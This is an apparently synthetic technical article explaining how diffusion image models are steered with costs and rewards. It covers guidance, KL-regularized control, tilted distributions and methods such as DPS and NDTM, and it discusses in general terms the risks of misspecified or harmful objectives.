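# Steering image diffusion models with costs and rewards, and the harm that badly specified objectives can do

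## What does it mean to steer an image model with a cost?

A diffusion model is an AI system that generates an image by starting from a grid of random numbers and removing noise in many small steps until a picture remains. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E work this way. Because the picture forms gradually, a program can steer it toward a goal along the way, as long as someone can express the goal as a number computed from the finished image, such as its distance from a blurred original or a predicted rating from human viewers. The number is called a cost if the program is meant to minimize it, or a reward if the program is meant to maximize it. This kind of steering often needs no retraining, so people can use one pretrained model for goals that its developers never considered. Some of those goals are harmful, and the number can also fail to capture the goal it was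 meant to measure.

### From noise to image

Training starts by ruining ordinary images. The forward process mixes each image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, random values drawn from a bell curve. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, give the mixture at step $t$ in one line:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so the image fades as the noise grows. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 steps. On its schedule, the weight on the original image is about 0.28 halfway through and below 0.01 at the end.

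Ho and colleagues then trained a neural network, the denoiser, to undo the damage. The training procedure picks an image, a step and some noise at random, mixes them by the formula above, and feeds the result to the network together with the step number. The network outputs a guess at the noise, and training reduces the squared difference between the guess and the truth. Theory favoured a loss that weights the steps differently, but the plain version gave much better pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it reached a Fréchet inception distance of 3.17, against 13.51 for the theoretical loss. (This metric compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.)

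To make a new picture, a sampler runs the denoiser repeatedly, from the noisiest step to the cleanest. It begins with pure noise. At each step it applies

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $\alpha_t$ is the single-step version of $\bar\alpha_t$, and $z$ is fresh noise of size $\sigma_t$. In words, the sampler subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales, and adds a little new noise back. Later samplers take far fewer steps: Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, got good images from as few as 25 passes through the network.

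At any noise level, some noisy images are more probable than others. The score, $\nabla \log p_t(x_t)$, is the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the log of that probability fastest. It equals the negative of the predicted noise divided by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so a sampler that subtracts predicted noise moves toward more probable images. Adding a second direction to the score can steer the sampler toward a particular sort of image.

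### The denoised estimate

Partway through sampling, the current image is mostly noise, which is little use to a program built to judge clean pictures. Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, offers a way round this. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, derive it for general noisy data, and for the mixture above it becomes

$$\hat x_0 = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \frac{x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

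The result is the denoised estimate, which is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is. Computing it takes a single pass through the network.

The estimate is an average of the possible clean images, so it may not look like a real image itself. If the noisy image could still become a face turned left or a face turned right, the estimate blends the two. Early in sampling, when almost any image is still possible, the estimate is a blur. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) adds that common features of the training data dominate the average, so estimates drift toward them and away from rare subjects. A score computed on the estimate therefore only approximates the score of the finished image. Lai and colleagues note that a common form of this shortcut assumes the possible clean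 images cluster tightly around their mean, which is a much safer assumption late in sampling than early.

Many systems run the whole process on compressed images, which adds a further complication. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. An encoder shrinks each image to a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, diffusion takes place on the latents, and a decoder turns the final latent back into pixels. Training a powerful model on pixels often took hundreds of days of GPU time, and compression reduced that substantially. However, as *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) points out, the final image can be no better than the encoder and decoder's own reconstructions. Some newer systems use a second diffusion model as the decoder, and *PiD* (2026) lists DALL-E 3 among them.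 When a steering cost is defined on the visible picture, its effect has to be traced back through the decoder to the latent that the sampler is changing.

### Guidance by label and by prompt

Guidance means changing the sampler's steps so that the finished image better meets a goal, with the model's weights left alone. An early goal was a class label. Suppose a user wants a picture of a malamute, and call that label $c$. The sampler now needs the score of noisy images given $c$. Bayes' rule states that $p_t(x_t \mid c) = p_t(x_t)\,p_t(c \mid x_t)/p(c)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and $p(c)$ drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on the pixels:

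$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log p_t(c \mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model already supplies the first term on the right. The second term is the direction in which changing the pixels makes the label more probable, and an image classifier can supply it.

Dhariwal and Nichol built classifier guidance on this identity. They trained a classifier on noisy images and, at each sampling step, shifted the mean of the next image by $s\Sigma g$, where $g$ is the classifier's gradient, $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step and $s$ is the guidance weight. At $s=1$ the sampler follows Bayes' rule as written. When $s$ is above 1, it produces more recognisable but less varied malamutes.

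One practical weakness of the method is that it is hard to train a classifier on images that are nearly all noise (Chen, Mei and colleagues, *An Overview of Diffusion Models*, 2024). A more troubling weakness is that researchers also follow a classifier's gradient to construct adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier gives a confident wrong answer. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the gradient scale tenfold without producing any. But in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans observed that classifier guidance can be read as an adversarial attack on the classifier. They also compared it to the training of GANs (generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator). GANs were known to do well on quality metrics that themselves rely on classifiers, and Ho and Salimans asked whether guided diffusion was doing well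 for the same reason. With any learned score, a sampler that follows the gradient may be improving the picture, or may only be exploiting errors in the score.

Their alternative, classifier-free guidance, dispenses with the classifier. One network learns to denoise both with the label or caption and without it, because training replaces the caption with a blank some of the time, typically in 10% of cases. At each step the sampler runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

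$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + \lambda\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the network's noise prediction with the caption, $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ is its prediction without the caption, and $\lambda$ is the guidance weight. This works because, by Bayes' rule, the conditional score minus the unconditional score equals the gradient that the classifier provided. At $\lambda=0$ the sampler ignores the caption, at 1 it uses the conditional prediction unchanged, and above 1 it amplifies the caption's influence. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) calls this the standard method for improving the quality of conditional diffusion models.

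Even guidance, the most ordinary form of steering, changes more than the property it targets. The guidance weight is usually set above 1, and Chen and colleagues point out that the resulting direction no longer matches the true conditional score. They add that there is no principled rule for choosing the weight, and that people raise it because benchmark results improve. They also review a mathematical analysis of a toy case that uses clusters of points instead of images. In that case, strong guidance provably reduces variety, and when the sampler takes large steps, it can split one cluster into two that were never in the data.

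### Costs and rewards

Labels and captions cover only what somebody annotated in the training data. A terminal cost $\Phi(x_0)$ is more general. It is any number computed on the finished image that steering is meant to reduce. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed. Classifier guidance is the case where the cost is $-\log p(c \mid x_0)$. To use another cost, the sampler can compute it on the denoised estimate and follow its gradient instead of the classifier's. A guidance weight sets how strongly the cost counts against staying close to the pretrained model.

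Many costs rely on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn images and text into numerical codes. Radford and colleagues trained the pair on 400 million image–text pairs in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), so that a picture and its description receive similar codes. The similarity between two codes can then be used to score how well any image matches any sentence or any other image.

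Restoring a blurred photograph gives perhaps the simplest cost. Pandey, Sofian and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Control for Guidance in Diffusion Models*, who treat guidance as a problem in control theory, use

$$\Phi(\hat x_0) = \lVert y - A(\hat x_0) \rVert^2$$

where $y$ is the blurred photo and $A$ is a mathematical model of the blur. The program blurs its candidate and compares the result with the photo, pixel by pixel. The diffusion model contributes what the photo lacks, namely the statistics of sharp images.

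To match a style, the same researchers compare the CLIP features of the candidate with those of a reference painting. They first convert each set of features into a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features occurs together. This discards most of the information about where things are in the picture. In their experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text prompt determined the subject and the cost pulled the image toward the painting's style.

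It is harder to write a formula for whether people will like an image. Lai and colleagues observe that people can dislike an image even when it satisfies its prompt. A common remedy is a reward model, a neural network that outputs a single rating for an image. It is trained on human judgements, often choices between two images. The sampler or a training procedure then steers the image model toward higher ratings.

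These numbers differ in how directly they measure what the user wants. The deblurring cost compares the candidate with an actual measurement. The style cost relies on CLIP's features to capture what a viewer would call style, and the reward model estimates taste from a limited sample of people and pictures.

### Who can attach a cost

Gradient-based steering requires access to the inside of the sampler. Open-weight models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, provide this access because anyone can download, run and change their weights. A person running such a model on their own computer can inspect the half-finished image at every step, compute any cost on the denoised estimate, pass the gradient back through the network and use it to alter the next step. Pandey and colleagues did this with the pretrained model unchanged. Anyone running the model themselves can also retrain it and choose which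 safety software, if any, to run alongside it.

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers. The user normally sends a prompt, perhaps with a reference image and a few settings, and gets back a finished picture. The provider keeps control of the weights, the intermediate steps and the filters. Someone with a scoring program could still steer crudely by requesting many images and keeping the best, but they could choose only among images that had passed the provider's checks.

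### What "an ill-defined cost objective" can mean

Pandey and colleagues end the final version of their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, with a two-sentence impact statement. In one sentence, they warn that restoration can introduce artifacts, which are undesirable in fields such as medical image analysis. In the other, they warn that, because the method relies on a terminal cost, people could use it for "the synthesis of harmful content using an ill-defined cost objective". An earlier preprint had no impact statement and no experiments with Stable Diffusion, and it left latent models to future work. The published statement gives no example of an ill-defined cost, and its wording could cover at least three problems with different causes and remedies.

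A cost can be a poor measure of a good goal. In deblurring, for example, the cost measures how well a restored image agrees with the degraded photo, but the user wants the true image. Lai and colleagues note that infinitely many sharp images may be consistent with one degraded photo, so a restored face can fit the photo perfectly and belong to somebody else. Learned rewards have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues present a theorem for a simplified setting in which realistic data fill only a flat subspace of all possible data. It bounds the gap between the reward a user asks for and the average true reward of the samples, and the largest part of that bound is often the error in the estimated reward. Asking for a higher reward also pushes samples further from the training data, which can lower their quality. A more accurate reward estimate or a lower target reward would help.

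A user can also state a harmful goal precisely. Someone who wants a humiliating fake picture of a real person may choose a cost that accurately measures likeness to that person. Such a cost is well specified in the ordinary sense, but the user's intent is harmful, so improving the cost would make the harm worse. Any remedy has to limit what the model can produce, who can steer it, or what happens to the images afterwards.

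Finally, a well-meaning developer can build a safeguard on a faulty definition of harm. Developers can also use costs, by steering generation away from images with a high harm score, which is a classifier's or similarity measure's estimate of how harmful an image is. If the score comes from a classifier that learned only to recognise nudity, the safeguard will miss a violent image, whether or not the user meant to produce one, and may distort a medical illustration.

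## How does a cost on the final image change what the model generates?

The harm a badly chosen cost can do depends on how far it can move a model from its ordinary output. A cost scores a single image, but a diffusion model generates some images more often than others, and steering changes how often each one appears. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a process over time, gives an exact formula for that change. The formula applies when a program minimises the cost together with a penalty for departing from the pretrained model.

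### The control problem

Let $p$ stand for the pretrained sampler and $q$ for the steered one. Each produces a whole trajectory, from the starting noise $x_T$ through the half-finished images to the final image $x_0$. Pandey and colleagues look for the $q$ that minimises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_q[\Phi(x_0)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p(x_{0:T})\big)$$

The first term is the average terminal cost multiplied by the guidance weight $w$. The second is the KL penalty. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable a trajectory is under $q$ than under $p$, averaged over the trajectories that the steered sampler produces. The penalty is zero when the two samplers behave identically and infinite when the steered sampler can produce something that the pretrained one never would. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Some papers put the weight on the penalty instead. For example, *Risk-Averse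 Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) multiplies the KL term by $\alpha$, which gives the same problem with $w = 1/\alpha$.

Suppose that at each step the pretrained sampler draws the next image from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and the program shifts the mean of that Gaussian by $\sigma_t u_t$, where the vector $u_t$ is the control, in units of the step's own noise. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is half the squared distance between their means, divided by the variance, so each step adds $\tfrac12\lVert u_t\rVert^2$ to the penalty. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) derives the continuous-time version, an integral of $\tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2$ over the trajectory. Because the penalty grows with the square of the shift, ten shifts of a tenth of a standard deviation add 0.05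 nats in total, while a single shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5.

### The tilted distribution

The problem is easiest to solve for finished images alone, leaving the trajectory aside. Writing out the KL divergence and moving the cost inside the logarithm gives

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_q[\Phi(x_0)] + \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(x_0)}{p(x_0)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(x_0)}{p(x_0)\,e^{-w\Phi(x_0)}}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*) - \log Z$$

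with

$$p^*(x_0) = \frac{p(x_0)\,e^{-w\Phi(x_0)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-w\Phi(x_0)}\big]$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and does not depend on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best choice of $q$ is therefore $p^*$, the tilted distribution.

Steering multiplies each image's pretrained probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the image's cost rises. If one image's weighted cost is 1 lower than another's, steering multiplies the odds of generating it rather than the other by about 2.7. If it is 7 lower, the odds are multiplied by about 1,100. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that developers of language models aim at a distribution of the same form when they fine-tune on human preferences.

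The original problem penalizes divergence over the whole trajectory, but penalizing only the divergence between final images would give the same distribution of images. The KL divergence between trajectories is the sum of the divergence between the final images and the average divergence between the trajectories that lead to each image. The second term is zero if the steered sampler reaches every image by the same trajectories, in the same proportions, as the pretrained one. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimal sampler does this and changes only how often each image appears. The proof assumes that the optimization can also choose the distribution of the starting noise, an assumption that most samplers violate.

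### A Gaussian example

A model that generates one number instead of an image shows what tilting does. Suppose the pretrained model produces numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the user wants numbers near 3. Take the weighted cost to be $w(x-3)^2/2$. The tilted density is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{w(x-3)^2}{2}\right)$$

Completing the square shows that this is again a Gaussian, with mean $3w/(1+w)$ and variance $1/(1+w)$.

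| Weight $w$ | Mean | Variance | Average of $(x-3)^2/2$ | KL from the pretrained model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.375 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 4.35 |
| 99 | 2.97 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 6.22 |

At $w=1$, the mean output is halfway between the pretrained model's mean and the user's target of 3. At $w=9$, half of the outputs exceed 2.7, a value that the pretrained model exceeds about once in 290 tries. Increasing $w$ also shrinks the variance, so the outputs become less diverse as they get closer to the target. Raising $w$ from 9 to 99 moves the mean only 0.27 closer to the target but removes nine-tenths of the remaining variance.

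*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) gives the formula for any number of dimensions. In a direction where the pretrained output has variance $s$, tilting moves the mean a fraction $ws/(1+ws)$ of the way to the target. With $w=1$, the mean moves 80% of the way in a direction of variance 4, but only about 1% in a direction of variance 0.01. Tilting therefore mainly changes features that already vary in the pretrained model's output.

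Domingo-Enrich and colleagues observed the same trade-off in a text-to-image model. They fine-tuned it at three reward weights, using a reward model called ImageReward, and measured how much the images generated from a single prompt differed from one another. This diversity score fell from 56.5 before fine-tuning to 43.1, 39.9 and 37.2 at weights of 1,000, 2,500 and 12,500. The score from a second preference model, which was not used in training, rose from 17.9 to 23.3 at the lowest weight, but only to 24.5 at the highest. The KL penalty preserved some, but far from all, of the original diversity. A rival method that follows the reward's gradient with no KL penalty, and relies on stopping early, reached a preference score of 24.4 with a diversity score of only 27.4.

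### From the final image back to each step

One way to sample from a tilted distribution is to generate ordinary images and discard most of them, keeping each with probability proportional to $e^{-w\Phi}$. *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) notes that this works whenever the reward has an upper limit, but that it can take very many attempts per accepted image. Methods from control theory can sample from the same distribution in a single pass by correcting every step.

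The correction depends on how promising a half-finished image is. Define

$$h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-w\Phi(x_0)} \mid x_t = x\big]$$

Here $h_t(x)$ is the average of $e^{-w\Phi}$ over the images the pretrained sampler produces when it finishes the noisy image $x$ many times without steering. The value function $V_t(x) = -\log h_t(x)$ is the lowest total of weighted terminal cost and remaining KL penalty that any steering could achieve from $x$ onward.

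In continuous time, the value function satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the standard equation of optimal control, which is hard to solve because it contains the square of the value function's gradient. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that rewriting the equation in terms of $h$ makes the squared terms cancel. The resulting equation is linear, and the average over unsteered trajectories solves it, so a program can work out the value of the best steering by running the sampler without steering.

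To get the tilted distribution, the sampler multiplies the probability of each possible next image by how promising that image is:

$$p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\frac{h_{t-1}(x_{t-1})}{h_t(x_t)}$$

This reweighting is called Doob's h-transform. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1, since $h_t(x_t)$ is the average of $h_{t-1}$ over the possible next images. If we multiply the factors for all the steps, everything cancels except $e^{-w\Phi(x_0)}/h_T(x_T)$.

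When the steps are small, the reweighting amounts to a shift. The pretrained step is a Gaussian, and over such a short distance $\log h$ is close to a straight line. A Gaussian multiplied by the exponential of a straight line is another Gaussian with the same variance and a new mean. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance*, use this argument to derive the corrected step:

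$$\text{new mean} = \text{old mean} + \sigma_t^2\,\nabla \log h_t(x_t)$$

The correction to the drift, the sampler's average direction of movement, points toward noisy images from which the unsteered model would more often produce a low-cost final image. Uehara and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that replacing $\log h_t$ with $-w\Phi(x_t)$, which uses the cost of the noisy image itself, is not a valid shortcut. The gradients of the two agree only at the very end of sampling, when no noise is left. Earlier, the correction has to account for all the final images the noisy image might still become.

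Computing $h_t$ exactly would require averaging over all those finishes at every step. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe that practical steering methods generally target the tilted distribution and differ in how they approximate $h_t$.

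### Classifier guidance as a special case

Suppose the cost is $\Phi(x_0) = -\log p(c\mid x_0)$, where $c$ is a label such as "malamute", and the weight is 1. Then $e^{-\Phi(x_0)}$ is just $p(c\mid x_0)$, and averaging it over the possible finished images gives

$$h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[p(c\mid x_0)\mid x_t = x\big] = p_t(c\mid x)$$

The optimal correction becomes $\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t(c\mid x_t)$, which is the shift that Dhariwal and Nichol computed with a classifier trained on noisy images.

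Classifier guidance matches exact tilting only at a weight of 1. To strengthen the effect, people multiply the classifier's gradient by some $s$ above 1, whereas exact tilting puts the weight inside the average, as $\mathbb{E}_p[p(c\mid x_0)^s\mid x_t]$. Suppose every finished image is clearly a malamute or clearly not, so that $p(c\mid x_0)$ is always 1 or 0. Raising 1 or 0 to the power $s$ changes nothing, so exact tilting gives the same distribution of images at $s=10$ as at $s=1$, but multiplying the gradient by 10 still pushes the sampler ten times as hard. Pandey and colleagues also derive classifier guidance from their control problem, but their formula puts the weight in front of the logarithm, so it too agrees with the exact solution only at $w=1$.

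Photo restoration fits the same pattern, and there the weight can be calculated from the noise level. If the blurred photo $y$ contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ in each pixel, then $-\log p(y\mid x_0)$ is $\lVert y - A(x_0)\rVert^2/(2\tau^2)$ plus a constant. Setting $w = 1/(2\tau^2)$ on the squared-error cost therefore makes the tilted distribution the correct Bayesian posterior, in which each sharp image is weighted by how probable the photo would be if that image were the original. Using a larger weight amounts to assuming that the photo has less noise than it does. No such calculation exists for a reward model's rating of beauty, so the developer has to choose the weight by judgement.

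### The problem of the starting noise

The h-transform left behind a factor of $1/h_T(x_T)$, and most samplers cannot ignore it. They always begin with ordinary Gaussian noise, and steering affects only what happens next. The images they produce follow

$$q(x_T, x_0) = p(x_T, x_0)\,\frac{e^{-w\Phi(x_0)}}{h_T(x_T)}$$

which means that the program applies the tilt separately to each starting point. Suppose the starting noise alone decides whether the pretrained model draws a cat or a dog, with equal chances, and the weighted cost favours cats by 7. The tilted distribution would be 99.9% cats. The steered sampler still draws dogs half the time, because half of its starting points lead only to dogs and any change of course would carry an infinite KL penalty. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias.

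In the extreme case, the sampler adds no noise after the start, so the starting noise determines the whole image and steering under this formulation has no effect. Current models are often run this way. DDIM, a widely used diffusion sampler, usually works without added noise, and so does flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction to move the image.

Dandapanthula and Boffi worked out the intermediate cases for Gaussians. In the example with a target of 3 and $w=1$, exact tilting gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5. If the starting noise accounts for half the variance of the final output, the steered sampler instead gives a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.56, so its outputs move too little toward the target and vary too much. The shortfall in the mean grows as the starting noise determines more of the output.

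One remedy is to steer the starting noise as well. Uehara and colleagues' 2024 method learns a new starting distribution, proportional to the ordinary noise distribution multiplied by $h_T$, and Tang rigorously proves that this restores the tilted distribution. However, the method needs a second model to generate the starting noise. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) goes further by steering only the starting noise and leaving the sampler unchanged.

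*Adjoint Matching* removes the bias by changing the noise during fine-tuning. Its authors call a sampler memoryless if the final image is statistically independent of the starting noise. Every starting point is then equally promising, so $h_T(x_T)$ is the same constant for all of them. That constant is $Z$, and the formula above reduces to the tilted distribution. To make a sampler memoryless, the program adds so much fresh noise early on that nothing of the starting point survives. For the most common kind of flow matching, with time $s$ running from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, the noise level is

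$$\sigma(s) = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-s)}{s}}$$

This is about 14 at $s=0.01$, 1.4 at $s=0.5$ and 0.14 at $s=0.99$. For diffusion models, the schedule gives the continuous-time version of Ho and colleagues' original sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also prove that the memoryless schedule is the only fine-tuning schedule that lets the user switch to a different one afterwards. A developer can fine-tune with heavy noise and then generate images with none, and the output will still follow the tilted distribution if training has found the optimum. In a one-dimensional test, constant noise levels produced visibly wrong distributions, while the memoryless schedule matched the target.

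The formula for $\sigma(s)$ is infinite at $s=0$, so in practice the researchers offset it slightly to avoid dividing by zero. In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) avoid the heavy noise by fine-tuning with a noiseless sampler. They acknowledge that their method does not reach the exact tilted distribution, but report much faster convergence and more diverse images. In *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models*, Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo (2026) adapt a different formulation from thermodynamics. It assigns a reward to every noise level and allows any noise schedule.

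### Making rare content common

In the Gaussian example, tilting shifted a single number. Its effect on a category of images can be more dramatic. Suppose the pretrained model produces some category 0.1% of the time, and the weighted reward for images in that category is 7 higher than for all others. Tilting multiplies the odds of the category by $e^7$, or about 1,097. The odds rise from 0.001 to about 1.1, and the share becomes

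$$\frac{0.001\,e^7}{0.999 + 0.001\,e^7} \approx 52\%$$

Content that appeared in one of every thousand images now appears in just over half of them. A user could get the same mixture by generating images and discarding most of them, but this would take about 520 attempts per accepted image, compared with one for an exactly steered sampler.

The value function is $h = 1 + \pi(e^7 - 1)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the unsteered model would finish a noisy image in the rare category. It is about 2.1 when $\pi$ is 0.1%, 12 when $\pi$ is 1%, and 111 when $\pi$ is 10%. Even a small increase in a low probability raises $h$ a lot, so the steering correction starts to act while the rare category is still an unlikely outcome.

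The KL penalty for this change is small. The steered model is about 2.9 nats from the pretrained one, less than the 4.35 nats for moving a single Gaussian number to 2.7. Doubling the weighted reward to 14 raises the category's share to 99.9% and the divergence to 6.9 nats. The divergence can hardly go higher, because producing only a category of pretrained probability $\pi$ gives a divergence of exactly $\log(1/\pi)$ nats, if the images within the category keep their relative frequencies. That is 13.8 nats for content that the pretrained model produces once in a million images, and each further thousandfold drop in $\pi$ adds only 6.9 nats.

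A small KL divergence is therefore poor evidence that a steered model is safe. The divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, regardless of what the images show. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. If a program shifted every number in a Gaussian noise grid of that size by 0.27% of its standard deviation, nobody would see the change, but the KL divergence would again be about 2.9 nats. Removing the rare category altogether would give a divergence of only 0.001 nats, so a model that no longer produces harmful content can be much closer to the original than one that produces it half the time. If the pretrained model already gives harmful results for some prompt, a steered model with zero divergence gives them just as often.

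General guarantees of closeness do not help much here either. Tang proves an upper bound on the total variation distance between the original and tilted distributions, which is the largest change that tilting makes to the probability of any event. In the rare-content example, the true distance is 0.52 and the bound is about 17. Since the distance can never exceed 1, this bound gives no information, and it grows further as the KL penalty weakens.

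Exact tilting cannot create an image to which the pretrained model gives zero probability, because it works by multiplying each image's pretrained probability. Uehara and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that as the KL penalty approaches zero, the output converges to the best-scoring image that the pretrained model can produce. If the penalty is removed completely, the best-scoring image may be one that the pretrained model could never produce.

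This limit offers less protection than it might seem to. A sampler that ends by adding even a little Gaussian noise gives almost every image some tiny probability, so a true zero is unusual. Practical methods only approximate the tilt and may overstep the limit, and retraining the model on new pictures changes the pretrained probabilities themselves. The same multiplication also means that a safeguard with a finite cost cannot bring a category's probability down to zero. If half of a model's images for some prompt are harmful and their weighted cost is 7 higher than that of the other images, about one image in 1,100 will still be harmful after tilting.

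## How do working methods apply a cost or reward?

The exact steering correction is the gradient of $\log h_t$, where $h_t$ averages over all the images the unsteered sampler might still produce from the current noisy one. *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) points out that drawing even one of those images means running the sampler to the end. A 50-step sampler that averaged over 100 finished images at every step would run the network about 125,000 times to make one picture. Working methods therefore replace the average with something that takes less computation, and the replacement determines how much access to the model they need and what errors they make.

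### Scoring the denoised estimate

Hyungjin Chung and colleagues introduced a widely used replacement, Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), in 2022 for restoring damaged images. *Diffusion Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026), which applies it to a form of electrical imaging, starts from the same use of Bayes' rule as classifier guidance, but the likelihood of a measurement takes the place of the classifier. For a noisy image, that likelihood has no simple formula, so DPS replaces the whole distribution of possible finished images with its mean, as *Sequential Posterior Sampling with Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. For a general cost, this amounts to

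$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-w\Phi(x_0)}\mid x_t\big] \approx e^{-w\Phi(\hat x_0)}, \qquad \nabla\log h_t(x_t) \approx -w\,\nabla_{x_t}\Phi\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big)$$

At each step, the program runs the denoiser, forms the denoised estimate $\hat x_0$ and computes its cost. It then differentiates the cost through the network and shifts the next image in the direction that lowers the cost. Any differentiable cost designed for clean images works, so the method doesn't require a classifier trained on noisy images.

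The approximation can be badly wrong even for a model that generates a single number. Suppose a half-finished sample is equally likely to end as +1 or −1, and the cost is $2x^2$. The denoised estimate is 0, which has a cost of 0, but both possible outcomes have a cost of 2. Since the outcomes have the same cost, steering cannot reduce it, and the exact correction is zero. The approximation still produces a correction once one outcome becomes more likely. If the chance of +1 rises to 90%, the estimate moves to 0.8 and its cost to 1.28, so the gradient pushes the sample back toward even odds. The same can happen in an image model when the cost penalises turned heads. A blend of a left-facing and a right-facing head may look frontal and have a low cost, even if every face the model could produce from that point is turned.

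The shortcut can also get the strength of the correction wrong. Take the same two outcomes with a weighted reward of $3x$, and let $q$ be the probability of the better one, +1. The exact $\log h$ rises with $q$ at a rate of about 80 when $q$ is 1% and about 2 when $q$ is 50%. The reward of the denoised estimate rises at a rate of 6 whatever the value of $q$. In this example, the shortcut's correction is about 13 times too weak when $q$ is 1% and three times too strong when $q$ is 50%. Raising the guidance weight to compensate for the weak start makes the later overshoot worse.

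*Gaussian is All You Need* likewise warns that the approximation may become inaccurate at high noise levels. It adds that differentiating through the network can greatly increase running time and memory use. Pandey and colleagues found DPS very sensitive to the size of the gradient step and usually unstable on a difficult deblurring task.

### Searching for the correction at each step

Pandey and colleagues also use the denoised estimate, but their method, Non-linear Diffusion Trajectory Matching (NDTM), searches for a good correction at every sampling step by minimising a cost. The search is greedy, meaning that it chooses each correction as if all later steps would run without steering. The researchers argue that later corrections can make up for poor early ones, and they rely on their experiments to justify the simplification.

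In the theory, the control shifts the output of a sampling step. In NDTM, the control $u_t$ shifts the input instead. It is a grid of numbers the same size as the noisy image, and the program adds $\gamma u_t$ to that image before passing it to the denoiser, where $\gamma$ sets the scale. The network's output does not change in proportion to its input, which is why the method's name includes "non-linear". The program looks for the control that minimises

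$$C(u_t) = \kappa_t^2\lVert u_t\rVert^2 + \tau_t^2\lVert \hat\epsilon(x_t+\gamma u_t,t)-\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)\rVert^2 + w\,\Phi(\hat x_0)$$

The first term penalises a large control, and the second penalises a large change in the predicted noise. The third is the terminal cost, which the program computes on the denoised estimate of the shifted image. Together, the first two terms stand in for the KL penalty. A DDIM step forms the next image from a weighted sum of the current image and the predicted noise, and the control changes both. The coefficients of that sum give the two weights:

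$$\kappa_t = \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad \tau_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}-\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

A true KL divergence would also divide by the variance of the step. NDTM omits this division, so its penalty stays finite even when the sampler adds no noise. However, the output is then not guaranteed to follow the tilted distribution.

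At each noise level, the program does the following:

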